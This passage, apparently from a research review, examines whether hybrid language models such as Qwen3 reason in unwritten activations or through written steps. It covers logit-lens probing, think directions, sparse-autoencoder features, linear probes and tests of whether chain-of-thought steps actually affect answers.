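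Tests with invented facts are better controlled, because models can't have already learned a shortcut to the answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and then tested them on questions that required combining two facts. Without written steps, the models failed when both facts were invented, but they could succeed when one was invented and the other was ordinary knowledge. Models can therefore combine facts without writing out the steps, though less reliably than scores on familiar facts might suggest. When a hybrid model is in non-thinking mode, some answers that look like fast reasoning are probably recall.

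### Finding the unwritten steps

If a model computes 102 and 81 on its way to 164, those numbers should be somewhere in its activations. A common way to look for them is the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at a middle layer into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer.

Brauer and colleagues used it on DeepSeek V3 while the model added two facts over a row of ten dots. The first fact appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both facts were still there but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them. At layer 40, the answer position's direct attention to the question fell from 15.8% to 3–4%, while at least 13% went to the dots, which in turn attended to the question.

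To check that the answer depends on what the dots hold, they took pairs of problems with the same number to add but different facts. They copied the keys and values stored at the dots, which later tokens attend to, from one problem (the donor) into the other. With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's predictions, and the model gave it outright in 13% of cases. On the equations, the same swap gave the donor's answer in 6.4% of cases and changed the answer in 34.7%. The dots clearly matter, but the model must also use information from elsewhere, or it would give the donor's answer more often.

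Anthropic applied a refined lens to its own Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. It scores the tokens that an activation tends to make the model write, either next or later:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where:

- $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$.
- $J_\ell$ is a matrix that estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ alters the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts and over the current and later positions.
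- norm rescales the vector, $W_U$ converts it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Leaving out $J_\ell$ gives the logit lens, which works well in late layers but poorly in early ones.

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a crooked old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last layers it showed the rest of the word the model was copying, and none of the calculation appeared in the text.

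Over many such trials, the target appeared in a substantial fraction when the model was told to think about it, and almost never without an instruction. Larger models tended to do better. When the researchers suppressed the part of the activations that this lens captures, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. However, the expression has only two steps, and the model was told to compute silently, so these results don't establish whether Qwen3-8B does the same unprompted on a competition problem.

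The painting example makes it harder to separate written from unwritten steps, because every word of a non-thinking answer can serve as filler. While Qwen3-8B writes "To solve the problem, we are given", it has several positions where it can start on the mathematics. A longer answer therefore gives it more room for both written and unwritten steps.

### What turning thinking off costs on different tasks

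If unwritten computation is good enough for a task, turning thinking off should reduce performance only slightly. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-32B in both modes on questions that require several linked facts. In the easiest setting, the model received the sub-questions with their answers and had to identify which sub-questions depend on which others. The score, edge F1, is 1 when every connection is right and falls with each missing or extra one. Qwen3-32B scored 0.985 in non-thinking mode and 0.992 in thinking mode.

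When the model also had to answer each sub-question and cite the supporting paragraphs, its edge score again barely differed between modes (0.970 and 0.973), but its answer score was 0.419 in non-thinking mode and 0.579 in thinking mode. Turning thinking off can therefore lower scores on the same dataset very little or a lot, depending on what the model has to produce. The answer score counts overlapping words and may partly reflect phrasing, since Qwen3-8B scored 0.504 in non-thinking mode, higher than the much larger 32B model.

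For some instructions, thinking is a disadvantage. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested Qwen3 on 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing exactly 100 words or using no commas. Thinking lowered the share of prompts on which the model met every requirement by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on model size. Gains on some prompts partly offset larger losses on others. Qwen3-8B passed 5.2% of the prompts only with thinking on and 6.5% only with it off.

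Thinking raised scores by 5.3 points on average for requirements that concern the whole answer, such as counts and structure, but lowered them by 8.5 points for requirements that a single stray word or punctuation mark can violate. Senthil Kumar formed these two groups partly from the Qwen3 results, so the contrast within Qwen3 is expected. Four of Tencent's Hunyuan hybrid models provide a fairer test because the groups were already fixed. Thinking raised their scores by 10.6 to 20.1 points on the first group and lowered them by 5.3 to 9.6 points on the second.

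Some of the loss comes from longer final answers, which leave more room for mistakes. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss shrank to about 2 points. Activation patching while the model read the prompt restored lost passes more often for exact details (32% to 58% of the time, depending on model size) than for whole-answer requirements (14% to 40%). This fits the idea that the mode itself affects small details of form, while planning depends more on text the model has yet to write, but the experiment did not test that directly.

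*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking makes models read "some" and "or" more literally. "Some of the guests left" usually suggests that others stayed, but read literally it is also true if everyone left. On such questions, a model may score lower in one mode because it interprets the wording differently, rather than because reasoning is missing.

Written reasoning doesn't ensure that a model uses its ability to spot errors. In Pradhan and Goley (2026), *Trust, but Don't Verify*, models read a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a figure, and one backed its estimate with statistics that could not be real. Across six models, false statistics increased a source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. When Qwen 32B reviewed a customer-retention claim outside the discussion, it found the exact flaw in 95% of cases. Within the discussion, it questioned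 the statistic in its written reasoning only 16% of the time, and it still endorsed the source in 58% of those cases. Running the discussion with thinking off would show whether written reasoning reduces the bias at all.

### How much each route can explain

Written steps probably explain most of Qwen3-8B's performance on competition mathematics in non-thinking mode. Its AIME answers run to thousands of tokens, and problems at this level need long chains of dependent steps. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B scored almost nothing on such chains when it had to answer immediately. The hybrid trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Base also did little better on the AIME than a direct-answer model when it wrote little. Reinforcement learning in non-thinking mode lengthened Qwen3-8B's answers and more than doubled its AIME score, which also suggests that the written steps matter.

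Unwritten computation can explain more of a model's performance on short problems, such as combining two known facts or multiplying numbers. It may also account for much of Qwen3-32B's near-perfect score on dependencies between sub-questions, if the model wrote little beyond the connections it was asked for. None of these results establishes exactly how much unwritten computation contributes to Qwen3-8B's AIME score. To measure that, researchers would need to test the model on the same problems with no written steps.

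Even then, subtracting one score from another would not separate written from unwritten reasoning. Suppose the model solved 3% of the problems when it answered at once and 24% when it could write freely. Some of that 21-point gain could come from unwritten reasoning done while the model was writing. Each written step also depends on unwritten computation, since the model has to work out that 17 × 20 is 340 before it can write "340".

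A model might also write steps that play no part in producing its final answer. Baherwani and colleagues cite work in which researchers could read a model's final answer from its activations long before its written reasoning revealed it. Two models could therefore write the same solution and get the same score even if only one of them needed the steps.

Measuring a model's activations can help distinguish reasoning in the visible answer from reasoning that continues unwritten. When DeepSeek V3 solved equations in writing, Brauer and colleagues found that each intermediate value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. When the model wrote filler dots instead, the values were spread across the dots in the same order of layers as when it answered immediately. The same measurement on Qwen3-8B's non-thinking answers would show whether a value such as 340 first appears just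 before the model writes it or many words earlier. Researchers could test whether the model relies on a written value by changing it partway through an answer and checking whether the final answer changes to match.

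## Whether the internal difference between modes represents reasoning or style

When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode, its activations shifted along the think direction and its answers became more accurate, longer and more reflective. The direction might represent reasoning, meaning computation that makes a correct answer more likely. It might instead represent a tendency to write at length, in which case the accuracy gain comes from the additional steps. Or it might represent only the wording typical of a think block, such as "wait" and "hmm", which could improve answers by prompting the model to check its work.

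When the original model was given the trained model's values in the eight-dimensional think subspace, its accuracy and response length both rose, and its reflection words increased from 1.6 to 5.3 per response. Because these measures rose together, the swap also does not show whether the difference between modes represents reasoning or style.

### What holding the text constant excludes

Zhu and colleagues estimated the think direction by having the model read the same answers after each mode's prompt, which rules out differences in the answer text as an explanation. Think blocks contain more restarts, doubts and text than direct answers, so comparing the two would have produced different average activations even if the model processed every sentence the same way in both modes.

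Even when a model reads the same text in both modes, its activations may differ because of what it is about to write. After "So the speed is 3 kilometres per hour", a model in thinking mode may be about to write "Wait", while the same model in non-thinking mode is about to write the next line of the solution. The activations could also reflect how much more text the model is likely to write, or that a polished solution is out of place inside a think block.

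Averaging over tokens may favour these explanations. Suppose thinking mode changes the residual stream by (1, 3) at a token where the model checks an equation, and by (1, −3) at one where it compares two cases. The average change is (1, 0), which keeps only the part common to both tokens. Averaging would therefore preserve a constant preference for reflective wording, but could largely cancel out computations that vary from step to step. This might partly explain why the single think direction accounted for much less of the accuracy gained in training than the eight-dimensional subspace did.

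### Features that respond to typical phrases

Researchers also look for reasoning among the features that sparse autoencoders extract from a model's activations. They hope each feature represents one recognizable property of the text, and some researchers have identified features they associate with reasoning.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested such features in six models from the Gemma and Llama families, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text, then tried to show that these features detect something other than reasoning.

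They first inserted a few of the tokens that most activate a feature into web text that contains no reasoning. A feature that represents reasoning should barely respond to a stray "wait". Between 45% and 90% of the features responded, depending on the combination, but these figures include weak responses. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, for example, 23 of the 100 features responded strongly, 6 moderately and 16 weakly.

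For 248 of the features that passed this test, another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed which pattern the feature detects. It then had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, both by writing text that had the pattern but no reasoning and by paraphrasing real reasoning to remove the pattern. It found counterexamples for every feature. Many features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed. The failure of all 248 features would be stronger evidence if a feature for some other abstract property had survived the same search.

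Ma, Liang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why sparse autoencoders might miss reasoning. The training penalizes every active feature, so weak components tend to disappear. In a simplified version of their model, the autoencoder reduces every component by a fixed amount, say 0.5, and sets anything smaller to zero. If the word "wait" contributes 3 along one direction, 2.5 remains. But if the rest of the reasoning has the same total length spread evenly over 100 directions, it contributes only 0.3 along each and is removed entirely.

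By this argument, the autoencoder could miss the model's reasoning if it is spread over many directions. The researchers accept this and limit their conclusion to single features. Their results give good reason to distrust a "reasoning feature" chosen only because it is more active on reasoning text. The think direction also comes from comparing averages, so it needs similar tests, but the study did not compare the two modes of a hybrid model.

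### A probe that recognizes the dataset

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) use "reasoning mode" to mean the kind of reasoning a question calls for, although the title could be read as referring to thinking and non-thinking mode. Deductive questions ask what follows from given rules, inductive ones require generalizing from observations, and abductive ones ask for the best explanation. The researchers used Qwen3-14B, a hybrid model, with thinking off throughout.

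A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, distinguished deductive, inductive, and abductive questions with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. The experiment used 250 questions of each kind, but each kind came from a different dataset, so the probe could have recognized the dataset rather than the kind of reasoning.

To control for this, Sahoo and colleagues removed the part of the activations that they could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, barely above chance, and they concluded that the separation came entirely from format. That conclusion doesn't follow, because each dataset contains only one kind of reasoning. Removing the effect of the dataset roughly amounts to subtracting each dataset's average activation from its own questions, which also removes any average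 difference between the kinds of reasoning. They acknowledge that the control may have removed a genuine signal.

The steering experiment covered at most 15 questions, too few to settle the matter. Pushing activations from one kind of reasoning towards another corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one.

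The experiment still illustrates a problem for research on hybrid models. Qwen3's prompts for the two modes always differ by the empty think block, so a probe could tell the modes apart perfectly by detecting the block, even if the model reasoned the same way in both.

### Written steps that the model uses or ignores

Tests of whether a model uses what it has written provide stronger evidence of something beyond style. A line such as "Let me check: 340 + 68 = 408" looks like reasoning, but the model may already have computed 408 and not use the check.

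Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately afterwards, and recorded how much the probability of its original final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The true-thinking score is the average of the two effects:

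$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^*\mid C,s)-P(y^*\mid C,s')\big| + \big|P(y^*\mid C',s)-P(y^*\mid C',s')\big|\Big)$$

where:

- $y^*$ is the answer the model gives after its full reasoning.
- $s$ is the original step, and $s'$ is the same step with changed numbers.
- $C$ is the original text before the step, and $C'$ is that text with changed numbers.

Suppose changing a check lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, because the model can rely on those steps, and from 0.50 to 0.10 when they contain errors. The effects are 0.02 and 0.40, so the score is their average, 0.21. If we tested only with intact steps, the check would look almost useless.

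Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores "decorative". On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those from the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Some of these low-scoring steps were self-checks. In Nemotron3-Super-120B, deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

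Much of a think block may therefore have little effect on the answer. But the score is probably too low for steps that guide later writing. A step like "Wait, let me try another method" would hardly change an answer that the model had to give immediately, but it could change everything the model writes next. So a step with a low score isn't necessarily just stylistic.

The group then looked for a direction in the activations that controls whether the model uses a step. They computed it by averaging the residual stream at the ends of high-scoring steps and subtracting the average for low-scoring ones. To test it, they used problems where they had put an error into one step. If the model had still answered correctly, adding the direction at that step's tokens should make it use the step and get the answer wrong. If the error had misled the model, subtracting the direction should make it ignore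 the step and answer correctly.

The table shows the percentage of answers to AIME problems that changed as predicted, at the best layer for each method. The direction came from AMC problems. The random vectors had the same length as the direction.

| Model | Made to use the step: direction | Made to use the step: random vector | Made to ignore the step: direction | Made to ignore the step: random vector |
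|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 1.5 | 53.6 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1 | 38.0 | 2.5 | 47.1 | 29.4 |
| Nemotron | 39.0 | 6.5 | 91.2 | 76.5 |

The direction's effect is much more specific when it makes a model use a step than when it makes the model ignore the step. In Nemotron, a random vector alone undid most of the errors, perhaps because any disturbance makes a step harder to read. Adding the direction raised attention to the step by 193% on average. Increasing the attention directly at one layer had less effect, changing only 9.3% of answers in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

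Another experiment used cases in which the model wrote a correct self-check but still gave a wrong answer based on earlier errors. Adding the direction at the tokens of the check corrected about 51% of these answers at the best layer. The text of the check was the same with and without steering, so neither its wording nor its length explains the improvement.

It is unknown whether this direction resembles the think direction. The two could be unrelated, since one comes from comparing steps within long reasoning and the other from comparing prompts. Researchers could calculate both directions in Qwen3-8B and test whether moving the model into thinking mode also makes it rely more on the steps it has written.

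### Behaviours that become more common with reasoning training

Reflection words would be a good sign of reasoning if they predicted correct answers. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared thinking models with models trained to follow instructions, using 15,282 responses from 15 open models, some of which also process images. Most of these were separate models rather than two modes of one model, so the comparison covers differences in training as well as in how the models answer.

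GPT-4o labelled which of nine behaviours each response showed. The researchers calculated each behaviour's lift, which is the accuracy of responses that show it minus the accuracy of responses that don't. If responses with self-correction were right 70% of the time and the others 58%, self-correction would have a lift of 12 points.

Lift can mislead because models may express more doubt on harder questions. The researchers therefore also had Qwen3-4B answer 250 MATH problems eight times each and compared its answers to the same problem. The first column below gives the range across all six benchmarks. The other two columns cover only text problems, and the last gives the thinking model's result.

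| Behaviour | Share of responses: thinking models / others | Lift, in points | Difference on the same question, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% / 3–15% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Testing alternatives | 22–52% / 4–18% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% / 4–28% | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Confidence that matches the reasoning | About equal | +79.6 | +30.5 |

Longer responses leave more room for every behaviour, but length does not fully explain the differences. When the researchers grouped the text models' responses by length, the first three behaviours were still more common in thinking models in every group except the shortest.

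Expressing uncertainty seems to be mostly style, since it has almost no relation to accuracy on the same question. Self-correction, however, predicts a correct answer on the same question nearly as well as well-matched confidence does. This link is much stronger in the thinking model (26.7 points) than in the version trained to follow instructions (7.8 points). When a response contains an error, self-correction is also associated with a 39-point higher chance of reaching the right answer. The paper's title therefore fits uncertainty better than self-correction.

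The large lift for well-matched confidence is harder to interpret. GPT-4o had access to the correct answer while labelling, so it may have labelled confident wrong answers as overconfident because they were wrong. Text responses labelled as having well-matched confidence were correct 99.6% of the time. Nyandwi and colleagues describe lift as an association, which does not show that a behaviour causes correct answers.

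### Changing accuracy while length and wording stay the same

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that experiments on reasoning often change several things at once. Asking a model to work step by step, for instance, changes both the visible text and the amount of computation. To separate reasoning from style, an intervention would have to change accuracy without changing length and wording, or the reverse.

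The corrected self-checks come close to meeting the first condition, but they involve a different direction from the one that separates Qwen3's modes. The closest result in a hybrid model comes from He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. They used sparse autoencoders to compare prompts that ask for step-by-step work with prompts that ask for a direct answer, in six models including Qwen3-4B with a no-think instruction. At the first token of the response, before the model had written any steps, they selected features whose activation raised accuracy, whereas Ma, Liang and colleagues had selected features by activity alone.

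When Qwen3-4B was not asked to work step by step, activating a selected feature at the first token raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 34.5% to 60.0% and lengthened its responses from 32 to 141 tokens. The feature could simply make the model start writing out its work. But when asked to work step by step, the model used 421 tokens to reach 61.1%, so length alone predicts accuracy poorly.

The researchers then asked for step-by-step work and suppressed 25 of the features throughout the response.

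| Qwen3-4B, asked to work step by step | Accuracy before and after | Tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.1% to 12.1% | 421 to 479 |
| Logical deduction | 98.8% to 62.8% | 458 to 401 |
| GPQA | 18.8% to 21.7% | 510 to 476 |

On GSM8K, accuracy collapsed while the responses stayed long, which is roughly what the test requires, but a token limit may have cut some responses off. GPQA responses averaged 510 tokens with very little variation, which suggests a limit of about 512, and the GPQA score before suppression was below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If GSM8K had the same limit, many responses generated under suppression may have stopped before giving an answer. The logical deduction result avoids this problem because the responses became shorter. Suppressing 25 equally active features chosen at random would show whether the damage is specific to the features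 originally suppressed.

Responses of similar length can still differ in wording. He, Xiong and colleagues tested wording separately by asking Llama-3.1-8B to restate the problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without calculating anything. The feature they had identified was even less active during these restatements than when the model answered directly, so it does not simply detect those words. It could still represent an intention to write calculations.

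Nyandwi and colleagues instead changed the model's wording, by telling Qwen3-4B-Thinking to express doubt at every step. The share of MATH responses that expressed uncertainty rose from 55.0% to 97.6%, while accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 46.3%. Adding words of doubt is evidently not enough to produce thinking mode's higher accuracy. The instruction may also have disrupted the reasoning, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of wording.

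For Qwen3-8B, researchers could cut off a recorded solution partway, make the model answer immediately, and compare its accuracy with and without the think direction. The text would be the same in both conditions, so higher accuracy with the direction would mean that it improves how the model uses what it has read. If accuracy did not rise, the direction could still matter for reasoning, because a model may reason better mainly by choosing better steps to write, and this test uses steps that are already written.
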